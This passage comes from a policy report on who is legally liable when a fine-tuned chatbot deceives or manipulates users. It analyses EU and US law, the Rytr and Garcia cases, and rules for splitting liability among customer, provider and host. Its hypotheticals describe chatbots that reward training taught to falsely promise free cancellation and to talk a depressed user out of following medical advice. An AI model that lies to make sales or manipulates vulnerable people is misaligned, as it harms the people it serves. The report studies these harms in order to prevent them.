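| Ban on harmful manipulation | 2 February 2025 | |
| Duties for providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 | |
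| Chatbots must tell people they are AI | 2 August 2026 | |
| Duties for listed high-risk uses, such as credit scoring | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2026 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2027 |

Providers that released general-purpose models before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Omnibus also banned AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, with a deadline of 2 December 2026, but it added no rule about selling.

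### Bans on manipulation and deceptive selling

Article 5 of the AI Act bans some AI systems outright, including those that use manipulative or deceptive techniques. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* lists the conditions, all of which a regulator must establish. Someone must have supplied or used a system that uses such techniques. The techniques must substantially impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they choose something they otherwise wouldn't have. That choice must cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to cause it, and there must be a plausible causal link between the technique, the decision and the harm.

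The false promise of free cancellation could meet most of these conditions. Under the Commission's guidelines, the ban can apply even if nobody meant to deceive, although the text covers "purposefully" manipulative techniques. A company that only wanted more sales could therefore still be covered. The guidelines make an exception for accidental false statements, or hallucinations, if the provider has warned people about them. The broadband company would struggle to rely on it because its training rewarded the false promise. It would be in a stronger position if it had penalised false claims during training and tested the finished model.

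Significant harm is the hardest condition to meet. A $200 exit fee may not be significant harm to one subscriber, but regulators also consider how many people a system affects and how vulnerable they are. A separate part of Article 5 bans exploiting people's age, disability or social and economic situation. One of the Commission's examples is an algorithm that targets people in poor areas with advertisements for predatory financial products. A model trained on purchases could learn to target vulnerable people without anyone choosing them, as Williams and colleagues' model did with users who rewarded harmful advice. Fines for breaking Article 5 can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes.

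The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 is much easier to apply to a sales chatbot. It bans businesses from misleading consumers, including by leaving out important information, and doesn't require significant harm. A regulator only has to show that the practice is likely to affect an average consumer's decision, as the promise of free cancellation clearly is.

The directive also lets authorities require a business to prove its factual claims, and treat them as inaccurate if it can't. A shop whose chatbot said without any basis that a watch case was silicone, as El and Zou's model did, would have to find out whether the claim was true. The directive works less well against messages tailored to one person, because its average-consumer standard may not fit a pitch that the model uses only on people likely to believe it.

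In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Consumers can't sue under it. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their choice, whether or not the seller intended this. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits. The broadband company would have a weak defense against a deception charge if it argued that subscribers could have avoided the fee by reading the contract, because its own chatbot had contradicted the contract.

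| Law | Customer running the sales chatbot | Provider or host behind it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5 | Covered | Covered if it supplies the AI system, but probably not if it supplies only the model |
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Covered | Covered if it acts in the seller's name or on its behalf |
| FTC Act, Section 5 | Covered | Covered for its own unfair or deceptive conduct, which can include knowingly supplying the means to deceive |

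Under all three laws, the business that talks to the shopper is the easiest target. Under the EU directive, an agency that designs and runs the broadband company's sales chat might be acting on the company's behalf, but Alibaba, which only published the weights, almost certainly isn't. If a host falsely advertised its safety checks as a guarantee against deceptive models, that claim alone could break Section 5.

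### Rytr and the supply of deceptive tools

The FTC can also pursue a company that gives others the means to deceive, under a theory called "means and instrumentalities". It used this theory in a September 2024 complaint against Rytr, an American company whose AI writing service could produce customer reviews. The FTC said some subscribers had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews. It accused Rytr of supplying the means to deceive consumers, and of unfairly offering a service that produced reviews without regard for their accuracy. Rytr settled, and an order that December banned it from selling any service for generating reviews.

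The order lasted about a year. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan had told the FTC to review past orders that burdened AI innovation, and on 22 December 2025 the agency, under new leadership, cancelled this one (Wiggin and Dana, *FTC Sets Aside Rytr LLC Final Order*). The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* concluded that the complaint had never described a violation of Section 5. The complaint had not alleged that anyone published a false review, or that Rytr knew or should have known of such a use.

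The FTC did not abandon the theory itself. It listed three situations in which the theory can apply, and a fine-tuning service fits them to different degrees:

- **The company supplies deceptive marketing material.** The model writes the false promise on the host's machines, but the FTC distinguished between writing deceptive material and selling a tool that customers might use to write it. A host would rely on the same distinction.
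- **The product is inherently deceptive.** Fine-tuning has many honest uses, so this is very unlikely to apply.
- **The company knows, or has reason to know, that its customer will use the product to break Section 5.** This could apply to a host that keeps running the broadband model after complaints about false promises, or after seeing that the grader gives them higher scores than true replies.

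Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chairman, objected in 2024 that the case against Rytr would apply equally to makers of pencils, printers and billboards. The comparison works well for a developer that publishes a model's weights and never learns who uses them. It is less convincing for a host that stores the training data, runs the grader and produces every reply, because such a host, unlike a pencil maker, helps to work out which false statements sell best.

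Because this theory depends so heavily on what a host knows, it could discourage hosts from testing models. A host that checked the broadband model and found false promises would take a legal risk by continuing to run it, but could plead ignorance if it had never checked. The words "reason to know" limit that defence, but no court has decided how much a host should infer from a grader that rewards sales.

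The current FTC seems unlikely to test this soon. It stressed that new tools benefit consumers, even though almost all of them also have illegal uses. But the agency, not a court, dropped the Rytr order, and a future FTC could take a stricter view. A case with transcripts of false promises and a host that knew about them would also be much stronger than the one against Rytr.

### Companion chatbots and manipulative design

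A companion chatbot can keep people coming back without making any false claim about a product, so rules on deceptive selling may not apply to it. California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, regulates these chatbots directly. Operators must tell users that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person might think it was human. They also need a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. If they know that a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. The law lets injured users sue. New York has required similar reminders for users of all ages since November 2025.

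SB 243 doesn't restrict what an operator rewards in training. Chai Research could still choose the replies most likely to bring users back, as long as it gave the required notices. An earlier version would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop their chatbots from encouraging more use or giving rewards at unpredictable intervals, but legislators removed this requirement before passing the bill. The law applies only to the company that offers the companion to users, so a separate host that trained the model for retention has no duties under it. The law exempts chatbots that only provide customer service, which would probably include the broadband company's.

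The FTC has begun to study the commercial incentives behind companion chatbots. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and Character.AI, to explain how they test these chatbots and make money from user engagement. The orders did not accuse the companies of breaking the law.

In the EU, Article 5 could cover a companion that causes significant harm. One example in the Commission's guidelines is an AI toy that keeps children interested by encouraging them to take on increasingly risky challenges. The EU's Digital Services Act also bans deceptive and manipulative design, but only on online platforms such as marketplaces and social networks, so the ban generally doesn't cover a shop selling its own goods or an app that only offers chats with its own characters.

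The Commission plans to address some of these gaps with a Digital Fairness Act covering manipulative interfaces, addictive design and unfair personalisation. It consulted the public in 2025 and scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and national governments must agree on any proposal before it becomes law, which often takes more than a year. If they ban particular features, such as endless scrolling, a chatbot that learned to hold people's attention through its wording could escape the ban. A rule based on a product's effect on users would cover the chatbot, but regulators would probably need results from the operator's own retention experiments to prove a violation.

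## Liability for damages under current law

A subscriber deceived by the broadband company often has to claim compensation herself, even though a regulator can punish the company. The most important claims are negligence, strict product liability and misrepresentation. A defendant is negligent if it owed someone a duty of care and harmed them by failing to take reasonable care. Under strict product liability, the maker of a defective product must pay for the harm it causes, however careful the maker was. Misrepresentation is a false statement that causes a loss to someone who relied on it, and some versions require proof that the speaker was careless or dishonest.

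| Claim | What she must prove against the customer | Against the provider | Against the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation | The chatbot told her something false, and she relied on it and lost money | The provider is answerable for a statement made in another company's name | The same |
| Negligence | The company ran the chatbot without reasonable checks, which caused her harm | It owed a duty to a stranger, could foresee the harm and was careless | The same, for its part in training or running the model |
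| Strict product liability | The chatbot is a product, and a defect in it injured her | The model was a defective component, or the provider helped build it into a defective product | The same, and the host supplied more than a routine service |

The business customer is the easiest party to sue in every case. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could book a full-fare flight to his grandmother's funeral and apply for the bereavement discount afterwards, but the airline's policy required him to apply before flying. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) recounts that Air Canada called the chatbot a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and said Moffatt should have followed a link to the correct policy. A Canadian tribunal rejected this defence, and Moffatt won 812.02 Canadian dollars in damages and fees without needing to know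 who had built the chatbot or how.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), covers products that companies place on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", but the old directive stopped covering new products on that day, so neither directive would have covered a product launched on 9 December. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) closed the gap in May by changing the date to 8 December. Products already on the market stay under the old 1985 directive, which left it unclear whether software was a product.

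The European Union's new *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) establishes that software is a product. Its preamble includes software that people use over the internet and counts AI developers as manufacturers. Information is not a product, however, so nobody can use the directive to sue over the contents of an e-book. The broadband company might argue that its chatbot only supplied information. But the chatbot is a running program, and under the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product to be capable of unexpected behaviour is responsible if that behaviour causes harm. Courts will have to decide whether a chatbot's answers count as information or as the program's behaviour.

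The directive compensates people only for death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage and loss of private data. Its preamble excludes pure economic loss, meaning money lost without any such injury or damage. Deceptive sales usually cause this kind of loss, so a subscriber who paid an exit fee because of a false promise has no claim against anyone under the directive. She can still use national contract and consumer law.

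An injured person gets much more help with proof. She still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But once she shows that her claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, which could include the grader, the training logs and any safety tests, with protection for trade secrets. If the defendant doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if proving it would be excessively difficult and she shows that it is likely. She doesn't have to explain the inner workings of the AI to get this help, and the defendant may rebut any of these presumptions.

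Disclosure covers only what the defendant has. Microsoft, for example, logs only whether a fine-tuned model passed its safety tests. Keeping few records doesn't automatically trigger the presumption, unless the law required the provider to keep more.

### Training on the provider's own service

The broadband company counts as the manufacturer of its chatbot if it develops the chatbot or offers it under its own name. The model is a component of the chatbot, and its maker is also liable if a defect in the model made the chatbot defective. An injured person can then claim full damages from either company.

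Under a separate rule in the directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it becomes liable as its manufacturer. A modification is within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer performs it, or authorises or consents to someone else performing it. When a business trains a model on OpenAI's platform, OpenAI's software changes the weights at the customer's request, with OpenAI's permission. It is therefore very hard to argue that the training is outside OpenAI's control and that this rule transfers responsibility to the customer.

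Manufacturers can normally escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after they put the product on the market. They lose that defence when the defect comes from software or a substantial modification within their control. A manufacturer that performs the modification controls it regardless of consent. So when fine-tuning runs on the provider's own platform, the provider has a weak defence if it argues that its usage policy forbids deception and that it never consented to a deceptive model.

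The provider has a better defence as the maker of a component. It isn't liable if it proves that the defect was due to the design of the finished product or to its manufacturer's instructions. A grader that rewards retention looks a lot like such an instruction. The injured person could answer that the customer asked for loyal subscribers, and that the provider's training method and inadequate testing produced a manipulative chatbot. Both arguments are reasonable, and the outcome may depend on whether the provider could have spotted the problem in the grader.

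A company would find it harder to argue that nobody could have discovered the defect. The directive allows this defence, though member states can restrict it. The defence depends on the most advanced knowledge available, not on what the company knew. Williams and colleagues showed in 2024 that training on user feedback can teach a model to manipulate a vulnerable minority of users.

Unless product-safety rules set their own threshold, a modification is "substantial" only if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer didn't foresee in its original risk assessment, and also changes or increases the danger. This definition is a problem for fine-tuning, because a provider that sells it should foresee that customers will use it to change how a model performs. The better the provider's risk assessment, the less likely a customer's training is to count as substantial.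 This doesn't help the broadband company, which is already the chatbot's manufacturer.

Alibaba's licence for its open-weight model Qwen3 expressly lets anyone modify the model. If that counts as authorising the modification, every fine-tuned Qwen3 remains within Alibaba's control, including copies Alibaba doesn't know about. Under the preamble, a manufacturer doesn't consent to the integration of other components merely by making it technically possible or failing to forbid it, but Alibaba's licence goes further by expressly granting permission to modify.

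A court could avoid this result by applying the exemption for free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. It is unclear whether the exemption covers Alibaba, because Alibaba charges nothing for the weights but has a cloud business that may benefit from their popularity. If the exemption applies, the broadband company is liable for defects in Qwen3 as well as for those it adds.

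The host's liability is also unclear. If Amazon trains Qwen3 for the broadband company, a court could treat Amazon as the maker of a new component. It could also decide that Amazon only provided a service, which the directive generally doesn't cover.

### The claims against Google in Garcia

In the United States, liability for injuries comes mainly from state law. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida applied Florida law to an AI supplier. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with characters on the Character.AI app. She sued the company behind the app, its two founders and Google, which had employed the founders before they started the company and later rehired them.

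On 21 May 2025, the court let nearly all her claims proceed. At that stage, a court assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks whether they would support a legal claim, so the ruling did not find that either company had done anything wrong.

One claim treated Google as the maker of a component. Under Florida law, a component maker is liable if its component was defective and caused the harm, or if it substantially participated in building the component into a product and this made the product defective and caused the harm. The court accepted as sufficient Garcia's allegations that Google had contributed its own AI technology and that the app could not have existed without Google's cloud computing. It said it would not be enough for Character.AI to have used technology similar to what Google had made public. Google denied making the app or any component of it, according to Law360's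 *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.

Garcia also accused Google of aiding and abetting, which means knowingly giving substantial help to a wrongdoer. This requires actual knowledge, so ignoring warning signs isn't enough. Routine business services don't count as substantial help. Garcia pointed to Google's internal research on the dangers of LaMDA, the model on which she said the app was based, and to cloud services tailored to Character.AI. The court found it plausible that Google had actual knowledge and gave substantial help.

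A fine-tuning service is harder to classify. Many businesses can use it on the same terms, like a routine service, but each job produces a model for one customer. The court mentioned an earlier case in which a company had designed car seats with the carmaker Saturn. That alone didn't make the company a substantial participant in building the seats into the cars. A fine-tuning provider could argue that it, too, only made a part to order. A provider that also hosts the finished chatbot looks more like Google in Garcia's account, because the chatbot can't answer anyone without the provider's machines.

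The court treated the app as a product only where the claims concerned its design, not the ideas or expressions in it. The design choices the court cited included the lack of age checks and the characters' human mannerisms. Rewarding a model for retaining users is also a design choice, so a user harmed by such a reward would do better to base a claim on it than on a particular sentence the model wrote. The court also declined, for the time being, to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the First Amendment.

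The case ended without a trial, so no jury weighed the evidence. Duffy reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that a filing on 7 January 2026 showed that Garcia had settled with Character.AI, its founders and Google, and that the defendants also settled four other cases. The court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Other courts may find the court's reasoning about Google persuasive, but they don't have to follow it.

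### California's AB 316 and the AI LEAD Act

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants from arguing, as Air Canada did, that an AI caused the alleged harm autonomously. It applies to defendants who "developed, modified, or used" the AI. The first version, in the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), covered only those who developed or used AI. Legislators later added "modified", so the law clearly covers businesses that fine-tune.

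The law doesn't create a new kind of claim or make an existing one easier to prove. Business groups worried that it would stop defendants from presenting relevant evidence about an AI system, but the final text, in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, still lets them present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other parties' share of the fault. The broadband company therefore can't defend itself by arguing that the model learned to lie on its own. It can still blame the provider's training method, and the provider can blame the company's grader.

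Congress could still override AB 316. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies but displace state AI laws. Whether AB 316 would survive depends on the final wording.

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced another federal proposal, the AI LEAD Act, on 29 September 2025. PolicyRisk's *S2937* still listed it as "Introduced" in late August 2026. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January unless both chambers pass it first. Democrats, who will then take control of Congress, are preparing their own bills on AI companies' liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026).

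The US Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) counts financial injury as harm, so it could cover a subscriber's exit fee, but its treatment of fine-tuning is confusing. A "deployer" (a person or business that uses an AI system) takes on a developer's liability if it makes a "substantial modification", which must be a change that the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated. A provider that sells fine-tuning has authorised its customers to fine-tune, so the broadband company could argue that it made no substantial modification. If the provider was also being sued and could pay, the court would then have to dismiss the company from the case, even though the company chose the reward.

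Under another definition in the same bill, however, anyone who designs an AI system is a developer, and "design" includes fine-tuning. On that reading, the broadband company is itself a developer and stays in the case. The provider could also argue that its ban on deception meant it never authorised this training, but it would still have to explain why it hadn't reasonably anticipated that a model trained only on sales might lie.

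### The subscriber who paid an exit fee

The table shows the outlook for an overcharged subscriber and for an injured one under current law.

| Harm and claim | Customer | Provider | Host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit fee, misrepresentation or consumer law | Strong | Weak | Weak, unless it knew about the false promises |
| Exit fee, EU product liability | No claim | No claim | No claim |
| Injury, EU product liability | Strong, if the user can establish causation | Untested, but stronger if the provider ran the training | Untested |
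| Injury, US negligence or product liability | Plausible, but hard to prove | Uncertain, with some support from *Garcia* | Uncertain, with some support from *Garcia* |

Suppose the chatbot tells a shopper that she can cancel at any time for free. She signs up, leaves after seven months and has to pay a $200 exit fee. A rival's service with no minimum term would have cost her $5 more a month. A court that put her in the position she would have been in without the false promise would award her:

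$200 − (7 × $5) = $165

If the court instead treated the promise as part of her contract, she would get back the full $200.

Her claim against the broadband company is strong because the statement was false, it was about something that matters to buyers, and she can show what it cost her. If she has to prove carelessness, a grader that rewarded sales without checking the contract would be good evidence. Under Florida's deceptive-practices law, which Garcia also used, she would need to prove a deceptive act, causation and actual damages. EU countries must give consumers harmed by unfair practices a remedy, such as compensation or the right to end the contract.

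The company would point to the minimum term in the written contract. Air Canada's similar argument failed, but another court might give more weight to a document the subscriber had signed. She would also need a record of the chat, and the company may have the only copy. The amount is too small to justify hiring a lawyer, so she would probably have to use a small-claims procedure or join other subscribers. A joint claim could be harder because the chatbot may not have told them all the same thing.

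Her claims against the provider and the host are much weaker. Neither promised her anything in its own name, and courts are generally reluctant to make a company pay for a stranger's purely financial loss. Strict product liability in the United States usually excludes purely financial losses too. Aiding and abetting is her best option against a host that saw complaints about the false promise and kept running the model. She would have to prove that the host actually knew, which would be difficult against a host that had never read the complaints.

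### The subscriber who was discouraged from leaving

Now suppose the company trains its support chatbot for retention by giving higher scores to replies that tend to keep subscribers for another 30 days. A man with severe depression writes that his doctor has advised him to cancel because he spends his nights online and hardly sleeps. The chatbot replies that without his connection he would have nobody. He keeps the service, his depression gets worse, and he spends three weeks in hospital.

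In the EU, he could sue the broadband company under the new directive if it launched the chatbot on or after 9 December 2026. A medically recognised worsening of his illness counts as personal injury. People are entitled to expect that a support chatbot won't talk a sick person out of following medical advice, so he has a good argument that it was defective. A notice telling users not to rely on the chatbot wouldn't by itself make it safe.

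Causation is the difficult part to prove, because the claimant was already ill and might have got worse anyway. The transcript would help, as would the company's records if they showed that the model had learned to discourage people from leaving. If causation was still too hard to prove, he would have to show only that it was likely, and the company could then try to disprove it.

He could also sue the provider if it trained the model on its own platform. The provider's liability cap wouldn't apply to him, and the provider couldn't reduce what it owed him by blaming the broadband company. It would probably argue that the retention grader was an instruction from its customer. If that argument failed and the provider paid him, its indemnity might let it recover the money from the broadband company.

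In the United States, he would probably bring claims for negligence and defective design. The Florida court in *Garcia* found a duty where defendants had created a foreseeable risk and were in a position to control it. The broadband company fits that description well because it chose the training target and could have tested the replies. A provider or host could have blocked the model before release, but it might not have foreseen that someone so ill would use a broadband chatbot. All three could argue that the harm came from words rather than design. He would also have to prove causation without the EU's presumptions.

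He has fewer parties to sue if the company downloaded an open-weight model and trained it on its own machines, because there is no host and the developer may be exempt in the EU. If the company also went bankrupt, he might recover nothing. The directive allows member states to compensate people in his position through public or industry schemes, but doesn't require them to.

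## How liability should be divided

Under current law, the subscriber who paid an exit fee and the man who ended up in hospital can both sue the broadband company, but neither can count on a claim against the provider or host. Legislators could leave the law as it is, shift the whole cost to the provider, make the companies share it, or make the provider pay only when it was careless. The choice affects how many people get hurt, because a company that never pays for a harm has little financial reason to prevent it.

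### Tests for allocating liability

Economists usually judge accident law by the total cost of accidents, precautions and legal administration, an approach that Schäfer and Schönenberger (1998) associate with the legal scholar Guido Calabresi. It favours making the least-cost avoider liable, meaning the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply. In *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, Hirschoff and Calabresi (1972) asked which party is best placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on the answer. Knowledge therefore matters as well as cost, because a host that could cheaply add an honesty penalty won't do so for a risk it doesn't know about.

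Liability could also be divided according to control. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) treats an AI system as a set of layers, from the computers it runs on to the records of its conduct, and would make whoever controls a layer liable for failures in it. Under this rule, a contract that names the customer as the chatbot's owner would not make the customer responsible for layers it can't control.

Liability should depend partly on profit, because a company that earns money from a lie has the least reason to stop it. Ability to pay matters to the victim, but dividing liability that way would always put the largest share on the richest company, so it makes more sense as a rule for who covers a shortfall than as a measure of fault.

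These tests often point to different companies. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws from Steven Shavell's work on accident law the principle that if several parties can each reduce the harm, exempting one of them from liability encourages it to spend too little on prevention.

### Who is best placed at each step

| Choice | Who controls it | Who can prevent harm most cheaply | Who knows most |
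|---|---|---|---|
| Metric | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| Grader | Customer, though the host may run it | Customer for product facts, host for a standard check | Customer about its products, host about common flaws |
| Training defaults | Host, if it runs the training loop | Host | Host |
| Deployment gate | Host | Host, with facts from the customer | Host |
| Monitoring | Customer, and the host if the contract allows it | Customer for complaints, host for automated checks | Customer |

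The broadband company chose to reward sales, and it keeps the revenue and receives the complaints. It could have subtracted early cancellations from its sales count with little effort, so it is clearly responsible for the metric.

The host can test more cheaply than its customers because it can spread the cost of designing a test over many models. Suppose an honesty test costs $200,000 to design and $500 to run on each model. If 1,000 businesses each designed and ran their own, they would spend $200.5 million in total. A host that designed one test and ran it for all of them would spend $700,000, or $700 per business. *Principles for product liability with application to AI* makes a similar argument about design: a manufacturer makes a safety change once, while users would have to be careful every time. Malicious users are much harder to defend against because they adapt, but the broadband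 company isn't trying to defeat the safeguards.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) notes that the businesses that deploy models are often smaller and less technically capable than developers, even though they adapt the models for the settings where harm occurs. The host still depends on these customers for facts about the product.

The four rules below assume that the broadband company trains its model on the provider's own service, so the provider is also the host.

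### Customer alone

The case for making the customer bear all the liability is that it knows its own business. The Regulatory Review's *AI Providers Should Not Be Liable for Users’ Securities Violations* (2024) argues that a securities firm using a general-purpose model is more likely than the model's developer to be the least-cost avoider. The broadband company knows its own contract far better than OpenAI does.

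Hay and Spier (2005), in *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others*, give this argument a mathematical form. They model a product whose users can injure strangers. Leaving aside ordinary production costs, each unit costs society:

total cost = x + y + p(x, y) × d

The total cost is x + y + pd, where x is what the manufacturer spends on safety, y is what the user spends on precautions, p is the probability of an injury, and d is the damage. A user who has to pay for the damage bears this whole cost, because a competitive manufacturer includes x in its price. The user therefore wants the combination of safety spending and precautions with the lowest total, including a safer product if the extra cost is less than the harm it prevents. Making the manufacturer liable would not lower the total further.

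But this result holds only if users can pay, can see how safe the product is, and judge the risk correctly. Fine-tuning customers can't see how strict OpenAI's or Microsoft's safety tests are, and many won't know that rewarding sales can teach a model to lie. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) models a developer whose spending on accuracy is hidden from users, and finds that only the prospect of liability gives the developer a reason to spend more.

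Another weakness is that refunding the exit fees barely penalizes the broadband company. If 500 subscribers each pay $200 and all get their money back, the company returns $100,000 that it collected because of the lie. Apart from legal costs, it loses nothing, and it keeps the profit on the extra subscribers. Many people also won't claim a refund.

Supporters of the rule can answer that regulators could fine the customer, which would then demand better tests from its provider. Fines would help. A large bank might be able to negotiate for tests, but a mattress shop that accepts OpenAI's standard terms probably couldn't.

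### Provider alone

Making the provider pay would put pressure on the company with the most expertise and usually the most money. It would also simplify enforcement, because a regulator can supervise one provider far more easily than thousands of its customers. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) reports that Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers modify models, grew from over 1,000 organisations in early 2023 to over 18,000 by the end of the year.

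De Chiara and colleagues' model gives some support to this rule. In it, holding users liable is worthwhile only if it leads them to check the AI's answers. Once the AI is accurate enough that users don't need to check, holding the developer liable can improve it further.

Their users are experts, such as doctors and lawyers, who want correct answers, whereas the broadband company earns more when its chatbot gives a certain wrong answer. If the provider had to compensate the 500 subscribers, the company would keep both the exit fees and the extra sales, so it would lose no money by getting caught.

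The provider could recover the money from the customer through an indemnity, but then the customer would still end up paying, and there would be a second legal bill. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) point out that legal expenses already average more than a dollar for every dollar that product accident victims receive through the courts. They consider product liability least useful where markets and regulation are strong. But markets offer little protection against a hidden exit fee, because subscribers discover it only when they try to leave.

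A provider that couldn't recover its losses might refuse all sales work, even honest work. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung warn that duties on developers could lead them to prohibit modifications. A more sensible provider would charge extra for risky jobs and offer a discount to customers who accept an honesty penalty. But its prices can't account for every risk. If the broadband company introduced a minimum term a week after release, a true promise of free cancellation would become false, and the provider might never hear about the change.

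### Joint liability with contribution

Under joint liability, the victim can claim the full amount from either company, and the two then split the cost. This would help the man in hospital, who can't easily prove how much of his illness came from the retention grader and how much from the provider's training method. Zhang's *Liability for Third-Party Fine-Tuning* (2026) lists fragmented liability as a characteristic risk of fine-tuning. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) suggests borrowing from American law on toxic waste, under which any one polluter may have to pay for the whole cleanup unless it can prove that the harm is divisible.

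Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, propose dividing liability by running the same tests on the original model and the modified one. If only the modified model produces the harmful output, the customer would be liable. If the original also produces it, the provider would be liable. If the customer made an existing problem worse, both may be liable.

The broadband company would usually pay all the damages under this test, because the original model rarely lies. Hacker and Holweg absolve the original provider of liability because they assume it gave adequate instructions and no longer controls the modified model. However, a provider that runs the training and serves the finished model still has control. A fairer test would also include a version trained with the same data and grader, plus the safeguards a careful provider would have used. The figures below are invented.

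| Version | Misleading replies |
|---|---|
| Original model | 1% |
| Trained on sales | 9% |
| Trained on sales with an honesty penalty | 3% |

The sales reward added eight percentage points, and the provider could have prevented six of them. The customer could have prevented all eight by choosing a different reward, so the six points don't make the provider 75% responsible. A court would still have to compare their fault. Colorado's 2026 AI law divides responsibility between developers and deployers by relative fault in certain discrimination cases, according to *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026).

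The main objection to joint liability is that a careful provider with a small share of the blame could have to pay all the damages if the customer went bankrupt. Providers might respond by turning away small businesses instead of making their models more honest. Supporters can reply that somebody has to bear the loss, and a large company can do so more easily than the person harmed. That is a good reason to compensate the person, but the money could come from somewhere other than a provider that did everything it reasonably could.

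### Customer first, with a standard of care

Under another rule, the customer owes the full loss, and a provider that met a published standard of care is exempt. If the provider didn't meet the standard and this contributed to the harm, it pays a share based on its fault, plus whatever the customer can't pay. Hay and Spier recommend a similar order when users have too little money. The user pays first and the manufacturer covers the rest, whether or not it was careless.

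The provider's position is like that of an accountant whose client commits fraud. *Gatekeepers* (Kraakman, 1986) examines when the law should hold people liable for misconduct they didn't commit but might have prevented. A provider that decides whether a fine-tuned model can be deployed is able to prevent a great deal of misconduct, and this rule would make it liable if it didn't try.

De Chiara and colleagues also test a nearly opposite rule, in which users can escape liability by supervising the AI. Under that rule, making users liable remains worthwhile mostly when concern for their reputation has little effect on their choices. This condition fits a company whose subscribers don't find out about the exit fee until month seven, so the results are weaker evidence against the customer-first rule than they first appear.

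The biggest danger is that providers will treat the standard as a formality, running the minimum test and filing the result. They might also lobby for a standard so weak that every existing service passes. The standard should therefore never protect a provider that knew its model was misleading people, and a regulator should tighten it as tests improve. Joint liability would protect the victims of bankrupt customers better than even a good standard would, but a good standard gives providers a predictable way to reduce their liability by doing useful work.

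### The two harm cases under each rule

This table assumes that the victims have proved that the chatbot caused their losses.

| Rule | Exit fees | Hospital stay | What the customer has reason to do | What the provider has reason to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer alone | Customer pays | Customer pays what it can | Check for injuries, but check sales claims only if fines or lawsuits are likely | Little, beyond protecting its reputation |
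| Provider alone | Provider pays, and customer keeps the fees | Provider pays | Reward whatever sells | Test models, raise prices or refuse sales jobs |
| Joint liability | Either pays, then they split the cost | Either pays, then they split the cost | Check replies and collect evidence against the provider | Test models and avoid customers with little money |
| Customer first | Customer pays, with a share from a careless provider | Customer pays, with a share and any shortfall from a careless provider | Check replies and give the provider accurate product facts | Meet the standard and keep proof |

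Customer first is the best of the four rules because it gives each company a reason to do the work it is best placed to do. In the exit-fee case, it still needs support from regulators because refunds alone don't make the lie unprofitable.

### When a company can't pay

Suppose the man in hospital wins $150,000 and the broadband company has only $50,000. He gets $50,000 under customer-only liability, and the full amount under provider-only or joint liability. If the customer pays first, he gets the full amount if the provider broke the standard and $50,000 otherwise. Compulsory insurance for customers could fill this gap. Hay and Spier caution that insurance doesn't by itself make anyone more careful, although insurers could charge less for tested models.

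Covering shortfalls can also drive away harmless customers. If a provider can't tell which customers are risky, it has to spread the cost over all of them:

price increase = total expected shortfall / number of customers

Suppose 10 of a provider's 100 customers run sales chatbots, each with an expected shortfall of $10,000, and the other 90 use models to sort documents. If the provider spread the shortfall evenly, each customer would pay $1,000 more. If half of the document sorters then left, the increase for the remaining customers would be about $1,800. Hay and Spier show that when harmless users are the first to leave, society may be better off holding only users liable. However, the manufacturers in their analysis can't tell harmful users from harmless ones. An AI provider can ask what each customer rewards in training and charge accordingly.

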